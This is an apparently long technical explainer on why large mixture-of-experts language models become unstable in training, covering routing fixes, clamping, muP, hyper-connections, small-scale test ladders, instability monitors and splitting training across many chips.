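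Suppose an expert processes the two highest-scoring tokens in a sequence of four, and the first, second and fourth tokens score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. If the third token scores 0.3, the expert processes the first and second. If it scores 0.7, the expert processes the first and third. But the model uses its output at the second token to predict the third, so whether the expert processed the second token is a clue to the right answer. During training, the model can learn to use such clues to lower its loss. When it generates text, the clue is missing because the third token doesn't exist yet.

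Token dropping can cause the same problem. Some training software limits each expert's load and ignores the surplus tokens. With a limit of 1.5 times the fair share, the overloaded V4-Pro expert in the earlier example would drop 62.5 percent of its tokens. If the software drops the lowest-scoring tokens, a later token can displace an earlier one. Dropping the latest tokens in the sequence instead would prevent this, but the model would still lose the dropped tokens' contribution.

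Bias updates don't leak information this way, because they use counts from earlier batches. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that JetBrains trained without any limit on expert loads. Its training steps initially took about 15 percent longer than with a limit of 1.5, but the difference shrank as the router learned to balance the load.

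Dwarkesh also repeats rumours that expert-choice routing explains why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed and that token dropping caused problems for Google's Gemini 2 Pro. He offers no evidence for either claim and says he doesn't fully understand why such a small violation of causality would matter so much.

### The loss spikes in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek trained two V4 models, V4-Pro and the 284-billion-parameter V4-Flash. It reports loss spikes but doesn't say how many there were or which model had them. Returning to an earlier checkpoint let training resume, but the spikes came back. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the spikes consistently coincided with abnormally large values (outliers) in the MoE layers, and routing appeared to make these outliers worse.

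Normally, each update changes the experts and the router together. DeepSeek's Anticipatory Routing separates the two. At step t, the model processes the batch with its current parameters but sends each token to the experts it would have selected Δt steps earlier. To avoid the overhead of loading two versions of the parameters, the software fetches the batch for step t in advance, runs it through the model at step t − Δt, and stores the selected experts until step t.

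This requires an additional forward pass, which would normally add about a third to a step's computation. DeepSeek limited the extra time to about 20 percent by overlapping the pass with other work, including communication between experts. The method also runs only for short periods after the software detects a spike. The software returns to a slightly earlier point in the run, switches on Anticipatory Routing, and resumes normal training after a while. If the method were active for 5 percent of the steps, the whole run would take about 1 percent longer.

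The delay may help by interrupting a feedback loop, though DeepSeek has not shown that this is the reason. When an expert's outputs suddenly grow, they change the inputs to later routers, which may then select different experts, and updates to those experts change the outputs again. With Anticipatory Routing, a sudden change in the parameters can't affect the choice of experts until Δt steps later.

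Its other remedy acts on the outliers directly. The experts in V4 use a formula called SwiGLU, which first computes two lists of numbers from the input x and multiplies them entry by entry:

h = (A x) × swish(B x), where swish(z) = z · σ(z)

A and B are matrices of parameters, and a third matrix turns h into the expert's output. For large positive z, swish(z) is almost equal to z, so an entry of h can be the product of two numbers that both grow with x. Doubling x then quadruples the entry. DeepSeek clamped the first factor between −10 and 10 and capped the second at 10. With these limits, factors of 40 and 30 give about 100 instead of 1,200. The second factor needs no lower limit because swish never falls below about −0.28.

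DeepSeek used clamping throughout the training of both models and says this eliminated the outliers without making the models worse. It also says it has no comprehensive theory of why either technique works. An open-weight model from OpenAI had already used clamping, but DeepSeek had to devise Anticipatory Routing itself. At least part of the problem was therefore new, in the sense that no remedy was already available.

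Other experiments support the link between outliers and spikes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter MoE model whose developers also tried clamping and several changes to the router before choosing a penalty on the outputs of the MoE layers. The penalty is similar in form to the z-loss on output logits and mainly pushes down the largest values. Without it, the outputs kept growing and the loss then spiked, while the run with the penalty remained stable. This comparison is more direct evidence of the link than anything DeepSeek reports.

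However, the limit's effect depends on where it applies. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) clipped the numbers that pass from layer to layer, instead of those inside the feed-forward part. With a limit of 100 or lower, training soon diverged, and with a limit of 1,000, the loss spiked often and ended 0.006 higher. It concludes that models need some outliers to train well. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) found similar spikes in the activations of a small model with a simpler feed-forward formula, so SwiGLU isn't the only source of outliers.

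DeepSeek anticipated another instability when designing V4. The model passes information between layers in four parallel streams, which each layer mixes using a small matrix. Earlier versions of this design often became unstable during training when many layers were stacked. If each of 61 layers amplified the streams by just 10 percent, they would grow more than 300-fold. DeepSeek requires the matrix to have non-negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to 1, so the matrix cannot amplify the streams.

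### Failures that the loss did not show in Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun's model has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion of them per token. The team trained it on more than 17 trillion tokens with only one brief loss spike. Along the way, they dealt with three instabilities, two of which can develop while the usual indicators look normal.

The most visible one came from the Muon optimizer. Every matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are called singular values. Before Muon applies an update matrix, it brings all of them close to 1. Computing them exactly would be slow, so the software repeats a series of matrix multiplications that turns each singular value s into

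as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek's version mostly uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one repetition and 0.99 after two. The software first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, because larger values can grow rapidly. For example, 1.5 would become 4.5 after one repetition and more than 3,000 after two.

StepFun used a variant called Polar Express, which converges faster, and computed it in BF16. The loss occasionally jumped and never recovered, although restarting from a nearby checkpoint often avoided the jump. Simulations suggested that accumulated rounding errors in additions could, in rare cases, produce extreme values. StepFun moved only the Polar Express calculation to FP16, a 16-bit format with a smaller range than BF16 but eight times finer rounding, and the jumps didn't recur. DeepSeek found its own version stable in BF16,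 so the problem may come from combining Polar Express with BF16.

StepFun also found dead experts, whose outputs had shrunk almost to nothing and whose parameters had stopped growing or were shrinking. The term usually refers to experts that receive hardly any tokens, but the router was still sending these a normal share. One cause was a poor balance between the routed experts and the shared expert that processes every token. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that smaller models may learn this balance on their own but larger ones do so less reliably, and it recommends setting an explicit scale factor. Another cause was a penalty that forced an even load within each small portion of a batch. If a portion is mostly computer code, for example, the penalty pushes code towards experts that would otherwise specialise in something else.

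In the remaining instability, by contrast, the outputs of one or two experts in the deepest layers grew rapidly while those of the others stayed normal. The loss barely changed, so StepFun looked for the problem by comparing the largest output in each layer with the median. Scaling down the weights of the affected experts only delayed the growth, but clamping the values inside the experts stopped it. This supports DeepSeek's claim that clamping controls outliers, but it doesn't show that clamping prevents loss spikes, because the loss looked the same with and without it.

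StepFun attributes the growth partly to very common pairs of tokens, which lead an expert to specialise in one nearly certain prediction. SwiGLU can then produce extreme values, and Muon amplifies updates that keep pointing in the same few directions. Finding such experts requires a lot of monitoring. On 4,096 chips, the training software generated almost 6 million measurements per step, and StepFun had to process them on a separate server because each step would otherwise have taken roughly twice as long.

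Router statistics can also change when the model's behaviour has not. When JetBrains moved its model from 32 to 16 machines halfway through training, the balance loss fell noticeably. Kojic and colleagues traced this to the way the software averaged the loads.

### Six changes at once in Trinity Large

Arcee's Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. It selects 4 of 256 routed experts for each token, so each expert receives 1.56 percent of the tokens when the load is balanced, the same share as in V4-Pro. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports no loss spikes during training on 17 trillion tokens.

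In the first few attempts, before the final run, the load was fairly even at first but grew more uneven until some experts collapsed and the loss stopped improving. The team lowered the learning rate and made two changes to the normalization layers. Each change helped for a while, but then the same failure returned.

The team suspected the standard bias rule, which always moves a bias by the same amount. An expert with 1 percent too many tokens gets the same correction as one with four times its share, so the biases keep overshooting and can never settle. The new rule makes the correction depend on the error:

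change in bias = 0.0005 × tanh(2v), where v = (fair share − load) / fair share

The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1. The bias falls by almost the full 0.0005 at four times the fair share, where v is −3, but by only 0.00001 at 1 percent above the fair share. The software also averages each correction with earlier ones to reduce noise. In preliminary tests, corrections without an upper limit quickly evened out the load but led to instability later. Moonshot's Kimi K3 addresses the same concern by calculating the biases from the previous batch's router scores, according to Hernanz.

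Arcee was short of time and combined the new rule with five other changes. It replaced an 8-bit number format with BF16, added a small balance loss within sequences, and raised the number of initial dense layers from three to six. It also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence and added z-loss. The next run stayed balanced to the end.

The team couldn't say which of the changes had helped, but z-loss couldn't have kept the run stable at the start, because a bug had set its weight to zero. They turned it on mid-run, when they saw the largest logit still growing, and had to use a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilised the network.

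Arcee's two smaller Trinity models, with 6 and 26 billion parameters, each trained on 10 trillion tokens without a spike while using nearly the standard bias rule. The rule may have failed in Trinity Large because that model was bigger, or because it used a smaller fraction of its experts per token. The smaller models used 8 of 128 experts per token, four times Trinity Large's fraction.

### What a controlled comparison would add

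The three large models differ in many ways at once:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Step 3.5 Flash | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 196 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | over 17 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Routed experts chosen per token | 6 of 384 | 8 of 288 | 4 of 256 |
| First layers | 3 with fixed routing | 3 dense | 6 dense |
| Loss spikes in the final run | number not given | 1 | 0 |

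DeepSeek reports the most persistent spikes, and its larger model is by far the biggest of the three. That model was also trained on nearly twice as many tokens and used a new form of attention and new connections between layers. The reports therefore can't show that new instabilities start to appear at a trillion parameters, especially as experts also collapsed in the 400-billion-parameter model.

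They also can't show how much each remedy contributed. Anticipatory Routing always begins by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which by itself was often enough to get V4's training going again. To separate the two effects, DeepSeek would have to repeat the same few hundred steps from the same checkpoint, with and without the new routing, for several spikes. This would take little compute compared with the full run.

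Hernanz ran such a comparison on models with 55 and 108 million active parameters. Both runs in each pair started with the same weights and used the same batches, but one trained certain parts of the model with AdamW and the other trained them with Muon. Hernanz measured the gap between the largest and smallest bias in a layer, which shows how much the balancing method has to counteract the router.

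Muon increased the gap in the first MoE layer from 0.084 to 0.194 on average. Hernanz had expected it to make balancing easier, because the size of its updates to an expert doesn't depend on how many tokens the expert receives. With Muon, the inputs to that layer's router had a large component in common, so the router favoured the same experts for every token. Soon after the start, the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share of tokens. Subtracting the average input removed the overload during the first 3,000 steps and hardly changed the loss. The common component can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also widened in some runs without it.

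Labs disagree about which optimizer to use for the router. DeepSeek appears to use Muon, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses AdamW because Muon made its router unstable early in training. In Hernanz's experiments, switching only the router to AdamW made the loads less steady at the start and the final loss slightly higher. But the large models have 50 to 2,000 times as many active parameters as Hernanz's, and none of their reports includes data comparing the two optimizers.

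## Can the problems be found on small models first?

Hernanz's experiments help people building large models only if small models fail in the same way. If they do, a lab can find most instabilities cheaply before the expensive run starts, and the strong form of the claim is much weaker. But running the same recipe at a smaller size isn't enough, because many teams have seen instabilities in large models that didn't appear in small ones with identical settings. Researchers therefore have to provoke the failures in small models some other way.

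### Raising the learning rate

Wortsman and colleagues used high learning rates to make attention logits and output logits run away in small models. They trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and condensed the results into one number:

learning-rate sensitivity = average over the seven rates of [min(final loss, initial loss) − best final loss]

The minimum limits how much a diverged run can add to the sensitivity. Suppose an untrained model has a loss of 10.4, and five of seven runs end at 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4, while the two with the highest learning rates diverge. The sensitivity is 2.2. If a remedy such as QK-norm lets those two runs finish at 3.6 and 3.9, the sensitivity falls to 0.33, although the best loss hasn't changed. A team with a low-sensitivity recipe loses little by choosing a somewhat wrong learning rate.

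Two routine choices also lowered the sensitivity. One was a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. The other was setting weight decay independently of the learning rate. Common software multiplies the two, so raising the learning rate also pulls the parameters harder towards zero.

The study then tried to predict a failure. In each model without QK-norm, the team recorded the largest attention logit in the first layer after 2,000 steps. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve relating this value to model size. Every run with a logit above 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 crossed that level at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. The team trained that model, and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the value on the curve.

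This is good evidence that a lab can foresee an instability, though it is only one confirmed prediction, for a model one size larger than those in the data. The threshold of 10,000 also came from runs that had already failed. To see whether a test on a small model could have found this threshold, the team forced the attention logits of a 10-million-parameter model up to chosen levels. The loss worsened at about 1,000, and at 10,000 it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

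The team also used such trends to search for instabilities that were not yet well documented, and found that gradients shrink towards AdamW's usual ε as models grow or the learning rate rises. Molybog and colleagues had already blamed gradients this small for loss spikes. When Wortsman and colleagues lowered ε to 10⁻¹⁵ in a 4.8-billion-parameter model, its loss improved and its gradients no longer collapsed. With ε at 10⁻⁶, the model diverged.

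### Similar spikes with different causes

Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence and left sudden loss spikes aside. Spikes are harder to study on small models because they may have different causes there than in large models, as Molybog and colleagues warn.

One rival cause is a learning rate that is too high for the curvature of the loss. Take a single parameter x with a loss of λx²/2. The gradient is λx, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

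new x = (1 − ηλ) × old x

If λ is 100 and η is 0.01, x reaches the minimum in one step. If η is 0.03, x changes sign and doubles in size at every step. x diverges when ηλ is above 2. Wortsman and colleagues review research finding that curvature tends to rise during training until ηλ reaches this limit. The parameters then oscillate, sometimes with a loss spike, until they reach a flatter region. Adam has a similar limit of 38, with the curvature measured after Adam rescales each parameter.

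A high learning rate brings a small model to this limit sooner. The worst spikes in Molybog's study, however, came at the lowest learning rate, and the team attributed them to layers whose gradients had fallen below ε. Making Adam average squared gradients over fewer steps can prevent the curvature spikes, but it wouldn't get a frozen layer learning again. Before trusting a remedy found on a small model, a lab should therefore check that the large model shows the same internal signs as well as a similar loss curve. For the spikes in Molybog's study, those signs are gradients below ε and updates that cluster around two opposite values.

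### Settings that carry over to a wider model

Labs also use small models to find settings that will work the first time at full size, a method called hyperparameter transfer. The main obstacle is that the best learning rate changes with the model's width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best rate shifted about tenfold over this range, and the narrowest network's best rate made the widest network perform very badly or diverge.

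A network with one input, one output and n hidden units shows why:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

Under the usual rules, the u's start as random numbers of size about 1 and the v's as random numbers of size about 1/√n. Their products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum is about 1 at any width. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θu to each v, where θ depends on the error. This adds θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) to the sum, which is about θn because squares can't cancel. With the same learning rate, the output therefore moves 32 times as far at a width of 8,192 as at 256. Dividing the v's learning rate by n reduces this term to about θ.

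The input table of a very wide model would hardly learn if the whole network used a learning rate low enough for the other layers. The table doesn't need a lower rate, because each token just looks up its own row, without any sum across the width.

Maximal update parametrization, or muP, therefore has separate rules for each kind of parameter. With an Adam-type optimizer, widening a model 16-fold changes the settings like this:

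| Parameters | Typical size at the start | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input table | unchanged | unchanged |
| Matrices inside the layers | divided by 4 | divided by 16 |
| Output table | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |

The usual rules divide the starting size by 4 in both of the last two rows and leave all the learning rates unchanged. muP also divides attention logits by d instead of √d, because queries and keys line up during training, which makes their dot product grow in proportion to their dimension d.

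In the largest test, the team searched for good settings on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used muP to copy them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search used 7 percent as much compute as pre-training the large model. The resulting model beat the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter one. In translation models and the text model BERT, copying settings without muP made training diverge.

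The GPT-3 comparison has two flaws, which may account for some of the improvement. The team's rerun of the original recipe used a different form of attention by mistake. The rerun also used a 16-bit format, while the team trained the muP model in FP32 because numerical problems often made it diverge. Those divergences also show a limit of the method. The search on the small model found an excellent learning rate but did not expose the numerical problems the large model would have.

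According to *Tensor Programs V*, the best values for weight decay and other settings that prevent overfitting don't carry over from small models to large ones, because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer to deeper models worked in most tests but had no theory behind it, and the best starting size of the weights changed with depth. Wortsman and colleagues later found that muP kept the best learning rate steady as their models grew, which helps a lab find that rate. It didn't lower the loss or make the models less sensitive to the learning rate, so the range of safe rates was no wider, and the models still needed QK-norm at high rates.

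### More experts need different rules

An MoE model can grow in more ways than a dense one. A lab can add experts, widen each expert or let each token use more experts. Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, worked out muP's rules for three ways of growing and found that the rules often fail when the number of experts rises. The best learning rate changed, and some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

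The failure comes from averaging. At the start of training, each expert has its own random weights, so the experts' outputs point in unrelated directions. The average of M such outputs is about 1/√M the size of a single output, which is 0.25 for 16 experts and 0.06 for 256. Updates to the experts' output matrices don't shrink in the average, because all the experts receive the same error signal from the next layer and the updates push in a common direction. Adding experts therefore changes the balance between the parts of the layer's output. In the larger models, some of the changes that should pass through the experts almost vanished early in training and took many steps to recover.

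The team's alternative, the maximally scale-stable parameterization, aims to keep every one of these parts at a steady size as the model grows. How it does this depends on what is growing:

| What grows | Does the best learning rate carry over with muP? | Change to muP |
|---|---|---|
| Model width and expert width | yes | start the router's weights at zero |
| Model width and number of experts | not reliably | start the experts' output weights √M times larger |
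| All three | not reliably | give all experts the same starting weights |

The first change made little difference in practice. The second suits recent models, which tend to use many small experts, but it makes each expert's output grow with √M before averaging. The team says this could cause problems in low-precision arithmetic when M is very large. With the third, the experts start as copies and become different because the router sends them different tokens. Neither of the last two changes works in the case that the other is meant for.

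With these changes, the best learning rate stayed the same as models grew, and larger models once again did better than smaller ones. The team tuned small image networks with at least 15,625 runs for each way of scaling them up, but it tested language models only up to a width of 2,048, with 2.5 billion tokens of training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 3.5 times as wide and was trained on about 13,000 times as much text.

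The theory also assumes that a token uses the same fraction of the experts at every model size. Vankadara and colleagues list the case where that fraction shrinks as models grow as an open problem. Arcee reduced this fraction when it moved from its smaller Trinity models, which trained smoothly, to Trinity Large, where experts collapsed in the first attempts.

### A design that worked at 7 billion parameters

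A new architecture can also look safe in every small test. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to its input, so the original signal can pass through all the layers unchanged:

x_new = x + F(x)

Hyper-connections, the design behind V4's parallel streams, replace the single signal with several, which a learned matrix H mixes at each layer:

X_new = H X + the layer's output, shared out among the streams

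In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the design at ByteDance on dense models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and on a 7-billion-parameter MoE model. Each run used 500 billion tokens. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter dense model had frequent loss spikes, while the version with hyper-connections had none. The MoE model with hyper-connections learned 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary version.

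DeepSeek then tried it in an MoE model with 27 billion parameters. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the loss surged around step 12,000 and the gradients became unstable. To find out why, the team multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers together and calculated how much the product could amplify a signal in the worst case. This gain should stay near 1, but it peaked at about 3,000.

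Nothing in the original design stops small gains from compounding over the layers. To prevent this, DeepSeek forced the rows and columns of each matrix to sum to 1, as it later did in V4. The software rescales rows and columns in turn and stops after 20 rounds, so the result is slightly inexact. The peak gain was about 1.6, and training with four streams took 6.7 percent longer than without them. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that the weights used to read from and write to the streams must also be non-negative, so that signals don't cancel each other.

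Size may not be the only reason for the different outcomes, since the two companies used different recipes and data. DeepSeek also trained models with 3 and 9 billion parameters, but Xie and colleagues give no gain figures for the original design at those sizes, so it is unclear whether the amplification began at 27 billion parameters or had been growing unnoticed in smaller models.

Despite the surge, the unstable model beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks in the comparison, for example by 48.9 to 43.8 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. A team that looked only at final scores would have kept the design. DeepSeek found the fault in a model with about one sixtieth of V4-Pro's parameters, so a test that was small relative to the later run did reveal the problem.

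### Ladders of test runs

DeepSeek's three sizes formed a ladder, a series of growing test runs that use the same design. A ladder can reveal a trend that a single small model can't, and it lets a lab drop a bad design at the first size where it fails. The smaller runs need relatively little compute. DeepSeek increased the amount of text in proportion to the parameters, so if the active parameters also grew in proportion, each run took nine times as much compute as the next smaller one. The 3- and 9-billion-parameter runs together would then have added about 12 percent to the compute used for the largest.

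The drawback is that the smallest models get the shortest runs, and some failures, such as those caused by drifting output logits, only appear late in training. DeepSeek partly made up for this by training a separate 3-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, or about 330 tokens per parameter.

Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of training steps hardly affected learning-rate sensitivity, but this is reassuring only for similar recipes and run lengths. Even their doubled runs covered only about 26 billion tokens, and their standard recipe included z-loss, which counteracts the drift behind the time bombs.

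Trinity's smaller models had long training runs, yet the final model's problems did not show up in them. Smaller models are a fair test only if they resemble the final model in every respect that matters. If a lab changes the routing, the optimizer or the number format only for the final model, it is testing that change for the first time at the cost of a full-size run.

### Warnings before the loss moves

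When small tests miss a problem, a lab can still try to catch it early in the large run. The loss is a poor early warning because it often rises only after the damage has been building up for thousands of steps. Wortsman and colleagues used the largest attention logit for their prediction, but it is awkward to track in production because FlashAttention never stores the full table of logits. Engineers would have to modify its code or compute the logits again.

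Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, looked for better signals of training instability in an MoE model that uses 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters per token. They deliberately damaged the backward pass of attention by cutting binary digits from two of its inputs. In the most severe case, they kept no digits after the leading one, where BF16 keeps seven, and the loss began to rise at around step 19,000.

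Their monitor is based on the kind of rounding error that Qiu and Yao described, which keeps pushing the weights in similar directions. The software subtracts the attention weights of 500 steps ago from the current ones and computes the singular values s₁, s₂ and so on of the difference, starting with the largest. It then calculates

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

A matrix with four equal singular values has a stable rank of 4, while one with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.03. A low stable rank in the updates means that recent updates have concentrated in one direction. At step 15,000, the stable rank of the damaged run's updates was 51 percent of that in an undamaged run, although the damaged run's loss was still falling and its test scores were still improving. The stable rank of its weights was 96 percent of the undamaged run's, because the weights also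 contain their starting values and everything the model had learned before.

A second monitor measures how evenly the router spreads its probabilities for each token:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For 128 experts, the entropy is 4.85 if all the probabilities are equal and 0 if one expert gets all the probability. Counting the tokens per expert can miss such a collapse. If half the tokens go to one expert with probability 1 and the other half go to another with probability 1, those two experts still carry equal loads. In the experiments, high learning rates and small batches tended to lower the entropy. At the highest learning rate, 0.05, it stayed low even with a balance loss.

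Both monitors need a healthy run for comparison. Among the working open-weight models that Huang and colleagues checked, average entropy ranged from about 49 percent of the maximum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 94 percent in OpenAI's largest open-weight model, so no single alarm level would suit them all. In the experiments, attention was compared with that of an identical run without the damage, which a lab training its largest model doesn't have. The lab could use a smaller run from the ladder instead if healthy values stay the same as models grow, but the study tested only one size.

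Each monitor also covers only one kind of fault. When the attention monitors were already far from normal, the router's entropy had changed by less than 0.6 percent. This narrow coverage helps engineers locate a problem, but they need to have thought of the mechanism beforehand.

### Which problems small tests catch

A small test works best when a lab can create the conditions that cause a problem without a large model. A high learning rate is enough to reproduce growing logits. Reproducing late divergence takes a long run, sometimes with lower-precision number formats. A deep, narrow model might have exposed the amplification in hyper-connections, since the gain multiplies from layer to layer, but Xie and colleagues report no such test.

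Small tests are much less likely to reveal a failure that depends on several features of the final run at once, as may have happened with Trinity Large. They also miss failures whose cause nobody has thought to measure. A test on a single chip can't reproduce the faults that arise when thousands of chips work together, whatever learning rate it uses.

The strong form of the claim is therefore only partly refuted. The prediction at 4.8 billion parameters shows that some instabilities can be foreseen. But the team knew to watch the size of the logits because builders of larger models had already had trouble with growing logits. PaLM's developers likewise encountered output-logit drift at full size before Wortsman's team reproduced it in a small model.

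## Why can the same software not simply run on more chips?

Engineers who train a small model also learn little about how to divide a large one. If a model fits on one chip, a short program can train it. Larger models need software that splits the work across chips, and a split that suits a thousand chips may waste most of the capacity of fifty thousand.

The first constraint is memory. Training with AdamW and the usual mix of number formats takes 16 bytes per parameter (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019, *ZeRO*). The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each in 16-bit formats. The optimizer adds an FP32 copy of the parameter and two running averages, which take four bytes each. GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters occupy 3 gigabytes, but training them takes at least 24.

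V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the total is 25.6 terabytes, which would fill 89 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Muon keeps one running average instead of two, so 67 chips would be enough if it trained every parameter in the same formats.

These totals leave out the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the software needs again in the backward pass. According to NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes the company's open-source training software, training V4's predecessor DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips would need 199.5 gigabytes per chip, 131 of them for activations. The software can discard activations and recompute them later, but doing so for whole layers adds about a third to the computation. NVIDIA recomputes only the results that take a lot of memory to store but little time to compute, which saves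 42 gigabytes per chip and adds less than 5 percent to the computation.

### From full copies to shards

The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients, so every copy receives the same update.

This averaging is called an all-reduce and typically has two steps, a reduce-scatter and then an all-gather. In the reduce-scatter, the software cuts the list of gradients into as many pieces as there are chips, and each chip ends up with the total for one piece. In the all-gather, the chips pass these totals around until each has the full list. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), every chip sends (N − 1)/N of the list in each step, where N is the number of chips. For 8 gigabytes of gradients, each chip therefore sends 12 gigabytes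 over both steps in a cluster of 4 chips, and almost 16 in a cluster of 1,000. In theory, a larger cluster hardly increases the traffic per chip.

Data parallelism fails for very large models because each chip must hold the whole model. On the 32-gigabyte chips of 2019, training this way ran out of memory at 1.4 billion parameters.

Rajbhandari and colleagues solved this with sharded data parallelism, in which each of N chips permanently stores only 1/N of the parameters, gradients and optimizer averages. Just before a layer runs, an all-gather copies its full parameters to every chip, and the chips discard these copies after use. The backward pass gathers them again. A reduce-scatter then sums the gradients across chips and sends each total only to the chip that stores the matching parameters. With 1,024 chips, V4-Pro's 25.6 terabytes become 25 gigabytes per chip.

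Each step now moves the equivalent of three copies of the parameters instead of two. This is often harmless because the chips can fetch the next layer's parameters while computing the current one. Dwarkesh, in notes on a lecture by the engineer Horace He, calls this method the default and says labs abandon it only when they have too many chips for it.

### Where more chips stop helping

Two formulas from the same notes show when that happens:

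compute time = 6 × tokens × active parameters / (chips × operations per second)

communication time = 3 × total parameters × bytes per parameter / network bandwidth of one domain

A domain is a group of chips with very fast links between them. Suppose that each domain has 72 chips and can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with the rest of the cluster, or 50 gigabytes per second for each chip. Suppose also that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. These hardware figures are illustrative, though NVIDIA measured similar speeds for DeepSeek-V3 on two recent chips. With V4-Pro's largest batch of 94.4 million tokens and two bytes per parameter, one step takes:

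| Chips | Compute time | Communication time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 11.1 s | 2.7 s |
| 5,000 | 5.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 10,400 | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| 20,000 | 1.4 s | 2.7 s |
| 100,000 | 0.3 s | 2.7 s |

Up to about 10,400 chips, the software can in principle overlap all the communication with computation. Beyond that, extra chips don't shorten the training step. With 100,000 chips, each would be idle about 90 percent of the time.

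V4-Pro reaches this limit early because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The chips have to move all 1.6 trillion parameters but compute with only 49 billion of them per token. A dense model with either parameter count would reach the limit near 340,000 chips.

A lab could double the batch size, which would double the crossover. But above a certain size, larger batches slow down learning, as Rajbhandari and colleagues note, and Molybog's theory links very large batches to loss spikes. Faster chips make the problem worse because they shorten the compute time but not the communication time. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues compared two generations of Nvidia chips in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). The newer chip computed more than three times as fast, but the links within a server were only 50 percent faster. Training used 60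 percent of the older chips' top speed and 41 percent of the newer chips'.

Their measurements also show that the formula overestimates efficiency. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with sharded data parallelism on up to 2,048 chips and kept the work per chip constant, so the formula predicts no loss of efficiency. Yet beyond 128 chips, the software could no longer hide the communication. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37 percent, while power use per chip fell by only 6 percent. The all-gather slowed down because its messages travel around a ring of chips, and a longer ring adds more delays.

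A hybrid method gathers parameters only within a group of chips that together hold a full copy of the model. *DMuon-2* (2026) explains that the groups then need to exchange only gradients. But the most convenient group, a domain of 72 chips, is too small for V4-Pro. It has 20.7 terabytes of memory, and training the model with AdamW requires 25.6.

### Splitting the layers

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips. Suppose a layer multiplies its input first by matrix A and then by matrix B. One chip can take the left half of A's columns and the matching half of B's rows, and a second chip can take the rest. Each chip produces a partial sum for every element of the output, and the chips add these sums with an all-reduce.

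The chips in such a group work on the same text, so fewer groups have to share the parameters and the rings get shorter. Adding tensor parallelism raised throughput by 53 percent in the largest experiments by Fernandez and colleagues, which used 2,048 chips. Tensor parallelism wouldn't move the crossover in the V4-Pro example, because the formula already assumes that each domain receives every parameter only once and distributes it internally.

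Splitting the matrices across several domains would reduce that traffic, but the next layer can't start until the chips have added up the partial results. On a slow network, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, the chips reached less than 5 percent of their top speed.

Pipeline parallelism sends less data over the slow links. Each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next group. With four stages, each domain handles a quarter of the parameters. If the chips gather their parameters only once per pass, the communication time in the example also falls to a quarter, which moves the crossover to about 41,600 chips.

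The new cost is idle time, since the last stage has nothing to do until the first results arrive. Engineers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches. With p equally fast stages and m micro-batches, a pass takes m + p − 1 time slots, and each stage works in m of them:

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

In a four-stage pipeline, each stage is idle 43 percent of the time with 4 micro-batches and 9 percent with 32. If one stage is slower, the others have to wait for it. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers that take different amounts of time to run, so in NVIDIA's 16-stage version most stages get four layers, the first gets five, and the last gets two plus the loss calculation.

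### Moving tokens between experts

Even a pipeline with one layer per chip couldn't hold V4-Pro, because its training state averages 420 gigabytes per layer, more than a chip's memory. Tensor parallelism could divide the layers further, but V4-Pro's experts are only 3,072 numbers wide. Splitting each expert across eight chips would leave slices 384 numbers wide, which are too small to use the chips efficiently.

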